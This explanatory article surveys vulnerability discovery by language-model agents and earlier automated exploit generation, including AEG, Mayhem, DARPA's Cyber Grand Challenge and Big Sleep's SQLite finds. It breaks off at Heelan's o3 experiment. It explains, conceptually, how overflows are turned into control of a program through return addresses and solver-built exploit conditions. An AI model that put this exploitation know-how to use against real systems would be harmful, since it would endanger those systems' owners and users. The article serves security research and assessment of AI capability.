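# Previously unknown software vulnerabilities found by language-model agents

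## Vulnerabilities, exploits and what a model may have read about them

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its security rules forbid, such as revealing another user's files or running a stranger's commands. People have looked for these mistakes for decades, by reading code and with automatic tools. Since 2024, agents built on large language models have been finding them too, including many previously unreported ones in widely used software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that Google's agent Big Sleep reported such flaws as early as 2024. By April 2026, Anthropic was claiming that a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious ones.

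Language models learn from text, and the public internet contains a lot of text about vulnerabilities, including catalogues of them, explanations of how they arise and code from past attacks. When an agent finds a new flaw, it is unclear how much the finding depends on that material. This matters for judging whether a model that was not trained on attack code could still carry out attacks.

### One missing comparison

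A hypothetical program receives messages over a network. The first byte of each message gives its type and the second gives a length. If the type is 7, the program copies that many of the following bytes into a buffer, a stretch of memory reserved for 64 bytes. The programmer forgot to check that the length is no more than 64. Because a byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, a type 7 message can make the program write up to 191 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is stored next to it.

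Real code contains much the same mistake. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of its tests, describes a routine in the FreeBSD operating system that copied data from the network into a space with 96 bytes left. The routine checked the data's length, but against a limit of 400 bytes, and nobody reported the mistake for 17 years.

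Whether the missing comparison is a vulnerability or merely a bug depends on who can send the messages. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, require that a vulnerability harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and advise against counting behaviour with no security impact. If only the program's owner can send messages, he can crash his own program but do little harm, whereas a stranger on the network could write to memory he isn't authorised to change.

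One way to find the flaw is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Suppose the crudest fuzzer sends long messages of random bytes. One message in 256 has type 7, and 191 of the 256 possible lengths overflow the buffer, so the chance per message is 1/256 × 191/256, or about one in 343. At a thousand messages a second, the fuzzer triggers the overflow within about a second. If the type field were four bytes long instead of one, the chance would drop to about one in 5.8 billion and the same fuzzer would need more than two months on average, although the mistake in the code would be the same. Better fuzzers reduce this difference by keeping and altering the inputs that reach new parts of the code, and symbolic execution solves for the required value instead of guessing it.

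An overflow does not always cause a crash. A message of length 65 corrupts a single byte, and if that byte holds nothing important, the program carries on. Testers therefore build a special version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory use when it happens. AddressSanitizer, which Carlini and colleagues used, halts the program with a report even when only that one byte is affected. They came to treat it as a near-perfect check, since all 112 flaws that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser proved real.

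Overflows are memory-safety errors, which arise mostly in languages such as C and C++ that let a program write outside the space it has reserved. For an example of a logic flaw, suppose the invented program also accepts messages of type 9, which delete a stored record, but never checks whether the sender owns that record. The deletion violates no memory rules, so a sanitizer reports nothing and a fuzzer receives an ordinary reply. Recognising the mistake requires knowing what the program was *supposed* to do, and Carlini and colleagues concede that their near-perfect check for memory errors does not cover logic flaws. They list ease of verification among their reasons for writing mainly about memory errors, so the best-documented findings come disproportionately from the class that a tool can confirm.

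An agent is a language model that plans steps, runs tools, reads the results and continues without a person directing each step. The program around it, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, instructions, target and checks. Given the invented program, an agent might notice in the source code that the length can reach 255 while the buffer holds 64, write a message of type 7 and length 200, run it against a version with a sanitizer, and report the result. It doesn't have to guess the type field because it can read the value in the code, so a four-byte field would take no more effort than a one-byte field.

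### From private report to public record

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers did not know about when someone found it. Once the flaw is public and usually patched, it is called an N-day, and it remains dangerous on every system that has not installed the update. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. An attacker can use the patch to locate the flaw and then only has to turn it into an attack.

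Coordinated disclosure comes between the two states. The finder tells the maintainer privately and allows a fixed period for a fix before the details become public. Lbath and colleagues give the usual period as 90 days, though organisations vary it. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left its timelines open-ended by default. Under the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, Google's in-house team of vulnerability researchers, a vendor that shipped a patch within the 90 days got another 30 for users to install it, so a patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77.

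Disclosure deadlines are now getting shorter. Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. It will cut the 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). For reports from January 2027 onwards, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

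Both give similar reasons. A long embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime, and Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. Anthropic no longer believes that rediscovery is that rare. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* provides anecdotal support, recounting how the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks.

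When a vulnerability becomes public, it normally gets a CVE record, which is a numbered catalogue entry. The CVE Program requires each record to name an affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw if known, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference outside the record. It does not require attack code, and it only recommends naming the repaired version. A record alone may therefore contain little detail. More tends to be in the linked advisory, the patch or a researcher's write-up. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody can yet say how much of the rise is due to language models.

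Before a flaw is disclosed, the public web usually holds no text about it. Afterwards, advisories, patches and commentary appear in the places where model developers gather training data. Comparing the disclosure date with a model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to its training data, shows whether the model could have been trained on those accounts.

### Finding, proving, exploiting

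Reports about agents often fail to distinguish three achievements that differ widely in difficulty. In the invented program, finding the flaw means identifying the copy instruction and stating that nothing limits the length. Proving it means producing a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. A message of type 7 and length 200 that triggers the sanitizer is enough.

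Exploiting the flaw means using it to gain something. Sometimes a crash is enough, as when an attacker wants to take a service offline. Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines from across the network. To take control of a machine, the attacker must know what lies beyond the buffer and find something there worth overwriting, though the 191 stray bytes may not reach anything useful. The attacker must also get past the protections that modern systems add against such overwrites.

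Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that much of the world's video software depends on, and proved it by causing a crash. But the flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues think a working exploit would be hard to build. A flaw can also be easier to exploit than it looks. The researchers might have judged the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable from the source code alone, because a standard protection against overflows should have stopped any attack. They learned that the protection didn't cover that piece of code only when the model tried to write an exploit and succeeded.

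Models show the same gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 genuine flaws in Firefox, but in several hundred attempts it turned flaws it had found in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice. Its skill at finding bugs was a very poor guide to its skill at exploiting them. Mythos Preview narrowed the gap considerably a few months later.

In their survey, Lbath and colleagues rate systems separately on discovering vulnerabilities and on validating them, and they count a working exploit as one form of validation. A system that "validates" flaws may therefore have produced a crash or a complete takeover, and readers have to check the individual result to learn which.

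### Four kinds of text

The most direct help a model could get from its training data is text about the specific flaw it is looking for, such as the CVE record, the advisory, the patch, a bug-tracker discussion or a published attack. A model trained on such text may be recalling an answer. For example, when Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, in a few cases it referred to walkthroughs that others had published. *OpenAnt* (2026), a study of vulnerability discovery with language models, raises the same concern about the public collections of flawed programs that researchers use to test their tools, since models have probably trained on those too and a high score may reflect memory.

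Exploit text about *other* flaws is published attack code and written accounts of how people built attacks. Large public collections include Exploit-DB, Metasploit and many GitHub repositories. None of this text mentions the flaw at hand, but a model could still learn from it how to turn an overflow into control of a machine, or what to try when a protection blocks the obvious method.

General security text is a much broader category. It includes descriptions of flaw classes, such as buffer overflows and missing permission checks, and the advisories and patches for all flaws that have already been fixed. The CVE catalogue alone held 304,028 records published since 2018 when Lbath and colleagues copied it in October 2026. This category overlaps with the others, because a patch is general security text except in relation to the flaw it repairs, and a good advisory may include a working attack.

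The last kind of material is ordinary code and documentation, written by people who were not thinking about attacks. *Code-Augur* (2026), which presents another vulnerability-finding agent, notes that training data includes the code of many open-source projects. A model may therefore have been trained on the flawed routine itself, perhaps in several copies, with no hint that it was flawed. Documentation matters because it records what programs are meant to do. For instance, the OpenBSD flaw is in the code that handles a feature described in a public internet standard since 1996.

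Nobody outside the developer can determine which of these texts a hosted model has seen, so *AgentXploit* (2026), an evaluation of agents that attack other AI agents, does not claim to be free of contamination. Researchers have to test for contamination indirectly. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of how well agents separate real vulnerability warnings from false ones, gave three models only the identifier of a case from a public test collection and asked whether the case was vulnerable. All three answered at chance level, between 49.8% and 51.6% correct. The study then tested the agent on warnings from five projects whose fixes came 10 to 12 months after the training cutoff. The agent still scored 95.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms.

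These checks are sensible but modest. A model may have seen a file even if it cannot recall the label from the file name, and five projects is a small sample. More importantly, both checks concern only text about the specific flaw. Even if a flaw was fixed recently, the model had still seen exploit text, general security text and ordinary code before its cutoff. The same limit applies to the argument that a model cannot have remembered a flaw nobody had reported.

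An agent might need very little text to find the missing comparison in the invented program. The documentation of C's copying function states that it copies as many bytes as the caller asks for, and the declaration of the buffer gives its size. General security text would make the pattern easier to spot, since an unchecked length taken from a message is one of the oldest mistakes in the field. Exploit text seems more useful for doing something with the 191 stray bytes than for finding the flaw. But a small example with one flaw in a few lines is a poor guide to an operating system with millions of lines, and Carlini and colleagues credit language models with an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". The example therefore leaves open which of the remaining texts an agent needs to find a flaw that nobody has written about.

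## Automated exploit generation before language models

Computer programs were writing exploits, without training data, years before language models could. Most of the systems described here came from David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and his collaborators, who published the first in 2008 and won a public tournament with a later one in 2016. These systems used symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as unknowns and solves for values that make the program follow a chosen path.

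### Solving for an input

The invented program from the previous section copies the content of a type 7 message into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length. An ordinary test would run it on one particular message, whereas a symbolic execution engine runs it on a message whose bytes have names instead of values: *t* for the type, *n* for the length, and *c1*, *c2* and so on for the content. When the program tests whether the type is 7, either answer is possible, so the engine splits into two copies. One records *t* = 7 and continues into the copying code, while the other records *t* ≠ 7 and takes the other branch.

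A copy's path condition is the set of conditions it has recorded so far. After each split, the engine passes the path condition to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that none exist. If none exist, no input could take that path, so the engine abandons it.

The first copy reaches the instruction that writes to the buffer. The engine has a rule that no write may land outside the reserved space, so it uses the solver to check whether *n* can exceed 64 while *t* equals 7. The solver finds that it can and returns an example, such as *t* = 7, *n* = 65. A message with these values proves the flaw, but it corrupts only one byte and gains an attacker nothing.

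An exploit has to meet further conditions, which describe what the attacker wants. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, whose title stands for "automatic exploit generation", put the whole task into one formula:

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

Here ε is the input and ∧ means "and". Π_bug is true of inputs that reach the flaw and break the safety rule, and Π_exploit is true of inputs that leave the program in the state the attacker wants. For the invented program, Π_bug is *t* = 7 and *n* > 64. A return address determines where a program continues after the current routine. Suppose it is stored in four bytes that begin eight bytes past the end of the buffer. Π_exploit then requires that *n* be at least 76 and that *c73* to *c76* contain an address where the attacker's code is actually stored.

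The solver searches for one message that meets all the conditions, and it needs no example of an earlier attack. If no message qualifies, perhaps because the attacker's code is too long for the space, the system tries different code or goes back to looking for another flaw.

If the type field is four bytes long instead of one, and the program compares it with one fixed 32-bit value, random guessing takes about 5.8 billion tries. The solver's task is almost unchanged, because the path condition contains an equation that gives the required value.

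### From patches to whole programs

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues avoided much of the search by starting from a patch (*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*). Programmers often repair a flaw by adding a missing check, so an input that fails the new check in the patched version is probably an exploit for the old one. In the invented program, the patch would reject lengths above 64, and any type 7 message with a length of 65 or more would fail that check. Their system used an existing tool to list the differences between the two versions, built the conditions for reaching and failing each new check, and used a solver to find an input that met them. It then ran that input on the old version under a monitor to see whether it caused harm.

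They tried this on five Microsoft programs and got an exploit for each, including three for which they knew of no public exploit. Comparing the versions took from 17 seconds to just over six minutes. After that, the fastest successful method for each program took 6 to 104 seconds.

Any input that broke the safety rule counted as an exploit here. Three of the five crashed the program at first and took control of it only after repeated launches. One froze the whole machine, and one revealed protected files. The researchers confirmed these last two by hand because they had no automatic monitor that could recognise either outcome.

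AEG needed the source code but no patch. Avgerinos and colleagues demonstrated it on iwconfig, a Linux tool for configuring wireless connections with about 3,400 lines of code. AEG explored paths through the source until it found an unchecked copy, then solved for an input that overran the buffer. It ran the compiled program on that input to find where the buffer and the return address lay in memory, which source code doesn't show. With those addresses, it could write the exploit condition and solve the combined formula. Finally, it ran the program on the solution and checked that a shell opened, giving the attacker a command prompt at which to run anything. The whole process took less than a second.

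Running the compiled program matters because a mistake in the source code may be harmless in practice. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. Compilers usually round such a buffer up to 16 bytes, so the extra two bytes overwrite nothing.

In their main test, Avgerinos and colleagues ran AEG on 14 open-source programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities. It produced 16 working exploits, taking just under two minutes each on average. Two of the 16 used flaws that nobody had reported, one in expect, a tool for scripting other programs, and one in the downloader htget. An attacker could reach both flaws only through environment variables, which are settings on the machine itself. Avgerinos and colleagues admit that such attacks are "not terribly exciting", but AEG had found and exploited these two zero-days by 2011 without any training data.

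AEG generated ten of the exploits without any information from the user. For five, the researchers had to specify part of the input's form, such as the "@" that a mail program expects in an address. For one, they supplied a complete web request, because AEG otherwise got stuck on where to put spaces and line endings.

*Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) introduced Mayhem, which worked without source code, on the machine instructions that vendors ship. This made the search harder to manage. An engine that keeps a copy of the program running for every path runs out of memory, while one that follows a single path at a time must rerun the program from the beginning for each path. On one small test program, covering every path took about 25 seconds with all the copies running and 1,400 seconds going one path at a time. Mayhem keeps copies running until memory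 runs short, then saves some to disk and resumes them later.

Mayhem also handled programs that use the input to decide where in memory to look, for example to convert a letter to lower case using a lookup table. Earlier engines mostly used only one possible location. Mayhem kept the alternatives in the formula where it could, and it needed this to exploit more than 40% of its targets.

Mayhem produced exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, taking from two seconds to nearly four hours. Two of the flaws were previously unknown. For ten of the 29, however, the researchers gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the program. Those ten cases are evidence that it could turn a crashing input into an exploit, but little evidence of whether it could have found the flaw itself.

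### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The published tests all used programs that the researchers had chosen. DARPA, the US military's research agency, removed that choice in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for cyber reasoning systems, which find, prove and patch flaws without human help. At the opening event in June 2014, DARPA (2014) released DECREE, an extension of Linux built for running small, isolated test programs and incompatible with any other software. The incompatibility kept the contest's attacks from working anywhere else. DECREE also spared the entrants most of the complexity of a real operating system.

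More than 100 US teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge (Brumley, 2018, *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*). In the qualifying round, their systems received 131 unfamiliar programs with planted flaws and had 24 hours to return repaired versions along with inputs that crashed the originals. Price, Zhivich and colleagues, who designed the scoring and describe it in *House Rules* (2018), gave no points for attacks alone, so every system that advanced could also defend programs.

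Seven teams reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA (2016) published the placings and prizes, and Communications of the ACM reported the top three scores.

| System | Team | Where the team came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Company founded from Carnegie Mellon | 270,042 points, $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx | GrammaTech and University of Virginia | 262,036 points, $1 million |
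| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | University of California, Santa Barbara | 254,452 points, $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | Raytheon | Finalist |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | Berkeley, Syracuse and the startup Cyberhaven | Finalist |
| Jima | CSDS | University of Idaho, two people | Finalist |
| Crspy | disekt | University of Georgia | Finalist |

The systems ran on a stage, disconnected from every network, and their builders could watch but not intervene. Data passed between the systems and the outside only on Blu-ray discs moved by a robot. The event lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of it.

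All seven systems defended copies of the same programs, which the organisers had commissioned for the contest. In any round, a system could replace its own copy of a program with a patched one and attack its rivals' copies. Rivals could download the patched version and search it for remaining flaws.

An ordinary crash no longer counted as proof of a vulnerability. A system had to either crash the program with values agreed in advance in two of the processor's registers, one of which determines the next instruction, or extract four bytes from a region of memory filled with fresh random data. The crash stood in for taking control of a machine, and the extraction for stealing a secret. A computer could check either result exactly, and Price and colleagues had ruled out any scoring that depended on expert judgement.

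Each program earned points in each round according to a product:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke functions or slowed the program by more than 5%. Security was 2 if no rival had successfully attacked the program and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals the system had successfully attacked. A system that successfully attacked three rivals while keeping its own copy secure and fully available would earn 1 × 2 × 1.5 × 100 = 300 points. The factor of 100 comes from the event brochure, where fuzyll found it after the live broadcast had shown two contradictory formulas (*the only winning move*).

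When a system patched a program, that program scored nothing for one round. A perfect patch made up the loss by the end of the following round if rivals were attacking the program every round, but the system lost 200 points if nobody was attacking it. Brumley says Mayhem's makers thought it could be better to keep running the flawed original than to install a patch that slowed it by more than 5%.

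Under this formula, a system that did nothing and suffered no attacks got 200 points per program per round, half the maximum. That probably helps explain why the gap between first and last place was less than 11%. Mayhem won even though it had trouble keeping its programs available partway through. The final ranking therefore reflected patching and tactics as well as the ability to attack, so Mayhem's margin is not a reliable measure of its skill at writing exploits.

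One of the machines found and proved a planted flaw that imitated a famous bug in the mail program Sendmail. Researchers had studied the original bug because automatic tools failed to find it. Communications of the ACM also reports that the systems discovered flaws that the organisers had never intended to include, so nobody could have prepared answers to them.

### Fuzzing and solving together

Brumley's group had expected symbolic execution to find most of the bugs. By the end of the contest, fuzzing had found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. Brumley cautions that these figures count only the technique used in the last step. Often the symbolic engine found an input that reached a promising region of code and passed that input to the fuzzer, which then found the flaw.

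In the invented program with the four-byte type field, the symbolic engine solves the comparison once and gives the fuzzer a message with the correct type. If the fuzzer keeps those four bytes and varies the length at random, about three in four messages overflow the buffer. The engine doesn't have to follow every path beyond the comparison.

*Driller* (2016) describes a system that combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, which it uses only for conditions that the fuzzer cannot satisfy. On 126 programs from the qualifying round of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the system found as many vulnerabilities in the same time as the round's top-scoring team. In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, teams combined language models with these techniques.

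### Against human teams

Mayhem's prize included an invitation to that week's Capture the Flag tournament at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, where it would be the first machine to play against human teams. The organisers had adopted rules like those of the Grand Challenge, a format close to ideal for Mayhem. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the tournament, describes teams submitting patched programs, downloading their rivals' patches and losing points for inefficient patches.

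Mike Walker, who managed the Grand Challenge for DARPA, predicted that any finish other than last would be shocking. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, but was less than 2% behind the fourteenth-place team. It was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

Brumley also mentored the winning team, Carnegie Mellon's PPP, and he recalls that its members suspected a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it. He says Mayhem wrote an exploit in a fraction of a second because it could keep track of a combination of branches and memory contents too complicated for a person to follow. This anecdote comes from the founder of the company that sells Mayhem, but it is consistent with how the system works, since solvers are good at keeping track of such conditions.

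### Where solving stops

The number of paths grows too fast. Suppose the invented program copies the content one byte at a time and checks after each byte whether any remain. The engine splits at each check, which gives 256 paths for a type 7 message, one for every possible length. Ten such messages in a row give 256¹⁰ paths, or about 10²⁴. The 2008 experiments ran into the same problem in a Windows network component. When the formula covered two of the routines on the way to the flaw, it described 496 paths and the solver finished in 23 seconds. Adding a third routine raised the number to 10,416, and the solver ran out of memory.

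AEG reduced the number of paths by restricting the inputs in advance. For instance, when it considered only inputs of the maximum length, a copying loop had one path instead of hundreds, and AEG found nearly three times as many exploitable flaws within the time limit. But a restricted engine misses any flaw that only the excluded inputs trigger. If it tried the invented program only with length 255, it would miss a flaw that appeared only at length 0.

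The targets were also easier than current software. AEG did not try to bypass two standard protections, one that places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses and one that stops the processor from running injected data as code. Sean Heelan built a similar system in 2009 that combined a path formula with a condition for a successful exploit. He says in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* that the method can work where protections are limited, but he doesn't consider it a reasonable way to produce exploits for real-world targets in general.

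Results on real software lie between the contest and that verdict. In a study that Brumley describes, Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs. It produced 250 exploits that would open a shell, at about $21 each. That is fewer than one exploit for every 50 bugs, though many of the bugs may have had no security consequences. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* mentions a new flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that others had already fuzzed heavily.

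AEG and Mayhem handled few kinds of flaw. Of Mayhem's 29 exploits, 25 used buffer overflows and four used format-string flaws, in which a program treats the attacker's text as formatting instructions. Avgerinos and colleagues thought it would be straightforward to add support for overflows in the heap, the memory that a program reserves as it runs. They expected integer overflows, in which a result falls outside the range that can be stored, to be harder because they usually do harm only when the program later uses the result to reserve or index memory.

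Logic flaws are a deeper problem because a symbolic engine, like a sanitizer, has no information about what a program is meant to do. It can easily find the path on which the invented program deletes a stranger's record, but it won't report that path as a flaw unless someone adds the rule that only owners may delete records. Anyone who knew enough to write that rule would already be close to finding the flaw.

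One of the exploits from 2008 is only a partial exception. A filter in Microsoft's web server was supposed to keep visitors out of certain folders, but it failed to recognise addresses written with backslashes. Brumley and colleagues generated an exploit for this logic flaw automatically, but they had learned from the patch what was missing, and a person had to confirm that the exploit worked.

### Attack knowledge written by hand

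These systems show that an attacker doesn't need a model trained on exploit text. For the flaws they covered, it was enough to search possible inputs and reliably recognise success. The search also went beyond known attacks. AEG generated 3,265 different exploits in an hour from a single formula for iwconfig, and the 2008 system often produced exploits that differed from the published ones.

But the builders of these systems had put a good deal of knowledge about attacks into them. AEG had a library of about 20 ready-made pieces of attack code. It also had four templates, covering two ways of seizing control of a program and two ways of using that control to open a shell. Mayhem had a preferred method for exploiting an overflow and a simpler one to fall back on. Avgerinos and colleagues call AEG's methods classic and cite earlier publications for them, so text about exploits did influence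 the system, through the people who built it.

The exploit condition depended on this knowledge more than the other half of the formula did. To find an overflow, the engine needed little more than the rule that a program must not write outside its reserved memory, which follows from the definition of the programming language. To write the exploit condition, somebody had to know that overwriting a return address gives an attacker control of the program, and what to do with that control. The solver then worked out the details for each new program, but it couldn't have come up with the idea of attacking the return address.

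Similarly, neither AEG nor Mayhem could invent a new class of attack. Brumley's example is the timing attack, in which the attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes to respond. Avgerinos and colleagues had left timing attacks out of AEG because these attacks don't break the kind of safety rule that the formula requires. Brumley expected machines to be very good at checking all the world's programs for a new class of attack once a person had thought of it and programmed it in.

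## Finding a new flaw by starting from a known one

The programmer who forgot the length check in the invented program may have made the same mistake elsewhere, perhaps in the code for type 8 messages. Anyone who reads the patch knows what to look for. Searching for flaws similar to a known one is called variant analysis. Attackers have long done it by hand, and Google's agent Big Sleep used it to find its first flaw in real software.

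Project Zero says it chose this method because attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, so fuzzing was evidently not catching them. The team also thought the language models of the time were better suited to this task than to an open-ended search, because the model starts with a specific theory to test.

### The tools

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Project Zero had been developing since mid-2023, mainly to automate variant analysis. The name refers to the naps that researchers could take while it worked. Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe a scaffold with four tools that imitate a human researcher's working environment:

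- A code browser shows the source of any function or variable and finds the places that refer to it.
- A script runner executes Python, so the agent can do exact arithmetic and build complicated inputs.
- A debugger runs the target program, compiled with AddressSanitizer, and can pause it at a chosen line to inspect values.
- A reporter lets the agent give up or claim success. If it claims success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashes.

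Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of artificial test programs from Meta. Meta's researchers had given each model a whole source file and asked for a crashing input, with no room for reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow programs. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 when given one attempt at each program and 1.00 when given 20.

The results on a harder set were less clear. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 in 20 attempts, but many of the programs contained an accidental shortcut, a check that crashed on any unexpected character. After Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut, the score in 20 attempts was 0.55 with the tools and 0.32 without them.

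Meta had generated the programs artificially, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. The low scores in the original test therefore reflected the test's restrictions as well as the models' limits. Still, every program contained a bug that the agent could reach from the command line. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is finding the right place to look, which such exercises leave out. In variant analysis, the agent can use the known flaw to decide where to look.

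### The SQLite flaw of October 2024

By autumn 2024, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. The team chose SQLite, a widely used database engine, for its first extensive test on real software. They collected recent commits (recorded changes to the source code) and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a commit's message and code changes, and asked it to look for related problems still in the current code.

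The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a commit that made a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, where code supplies the contents on request. The agent inferred from the changed lines that the old code had probably mishandled the conditions in some queries, and it began reading the functions involved.

After several steps, the agent adapted a test from the commit, but the test failed because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the source for available virtual tables, chose generate_series, which produces a sequence of numbers, and wrote a query intended to reach the suspect code. It still had only a vague idea of what might go wrong there. The program eventually crashed, but in a different function from the one the agent had set out to test.

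The agent's explanations became much more precise once it had a crash to examine. SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. The code for generate_series subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a seven-slot array, without allowing for −1. A condition on the row identifier therefore produced position −2, and the program could write to memory before the start of the array. This is a stack buffer underflow, the opposite of the overflow in the invented program.

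The agent tested a copy of SQLite that contained an assertion, a check that stops the program when one of the programmer's assumptions fails. SQLite's developers had already written down the rule that their code broke, and the agent had to find a query that triggered the violation. Release versions omit the assertion, and in Project Zero's tests the stray write then corrupted a pointer that the program used moments later.

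The agent returned a one-line query that triggered the crash, along with an explanation that Project Zero considered almost ready to send to the developers. The team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so users were never exposed to it.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

People had fuzzed SQLite heavily for years, and the crashing query was short, but they had missed the flaw mainly because of how their fuzzers were configured. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, tested a build of SQLite without the generate_series extension. Another fuzzing setup included an older version of the function that didn't have the flaw. A third setup covered the right program, but few people seem to have used it.

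Project Zero then tried to find the flaw with the fuzzer AFL. The team included the two necessary keywords in the starting inputs, but 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing didn't find it. They then made the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, and concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to the crashing one. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code, but this helps little here because harmless queries can run the same lines as the dangerous one.

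AFL was a weak baseline for this comparison. Project Zero acknowledges that it is poorly suited to SQL, because most of its altered queries are invalid and SQLite rejects them at once. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They also gave no figures for the agent's failed runs or computing time, so the 150 hours of fuzzing cannot be compared with the agent's total effort.

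### The claim to be first

Project Zero believed its discovery was the first public example of an AI agent finding a "previously unknown exploitable memory-safety ..." in widely used software. But Google acknowledged that AI tools had already found other types of vulnerability, according to ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. Team Atlanta had found a less serious flaw in SQLite earlier that year, during DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and Project Zero says that finding inspired its choice of target.

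The least certain part of the claim is that the flaw was exploitable. The agent found the flaw and proved it with a crash, but Project Zero did not present a working exploit. Experienced researchers at Project Zero judged the memory corruption likely to be exploitable, and added that its effect depended on the compiler and its settings.

### A flaw that attackers already knew

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. An attacker who could feed SQL commands to an application might use it to make SQLite read past the end of an array. Google's threat-intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but couldn't immediately identify it. Google told The Hacker News that the group passed "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

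*A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) describes the flaw as "known only to threat actors". It was a zero-day in the usual sense, because SQLite's developers didn't know about it. It was probably absent from the model's training data too, since attackers rarely publish a flaw they are about to use. But Google's staff already knew that a flaw existed and had traces left by people who had found it. Finding a flaw with that information is much easier than searching a program that may contain nothing worth finding.

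Google has not published the indicators, so outsiders can't judge how much these narrowed the search. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, says a person doing Big Sleep's task would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to find the flaw. This suggests the search was already fairly narrow.

Google's accounts also differ on who discovered the flaw. Walker writes that the agent did. The CVE record, which CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) reproduces, lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Walker calls the flaw critical, but Google's score in the record is 7.2 out of 10, or "high". Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates it Important rather than Critical because the conditions for triggering it are fairly restrictive.

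Walker believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. That may be true, but the evidence is private. The case is stronger evidence that an agent can speed up an investigation than that it can discover flaws unaided.

### A test on the Linux kernel

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model source code and instructions, without an agent, tools, or a way to run the program. The code came from ksmbd, a Linux kernel component that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. Heelan had found a flaw by hand in the ksmbd code that handles Kerberos logins, and wanted to know whether o3 could find it too.

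The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program releases memory and then keeps using it. Heelan told o3 to look for this class of flaw, explained what ksmbd does and urged the model not to raise false alarms. He didn't mention the known flaw, although the code he supplied contained it.

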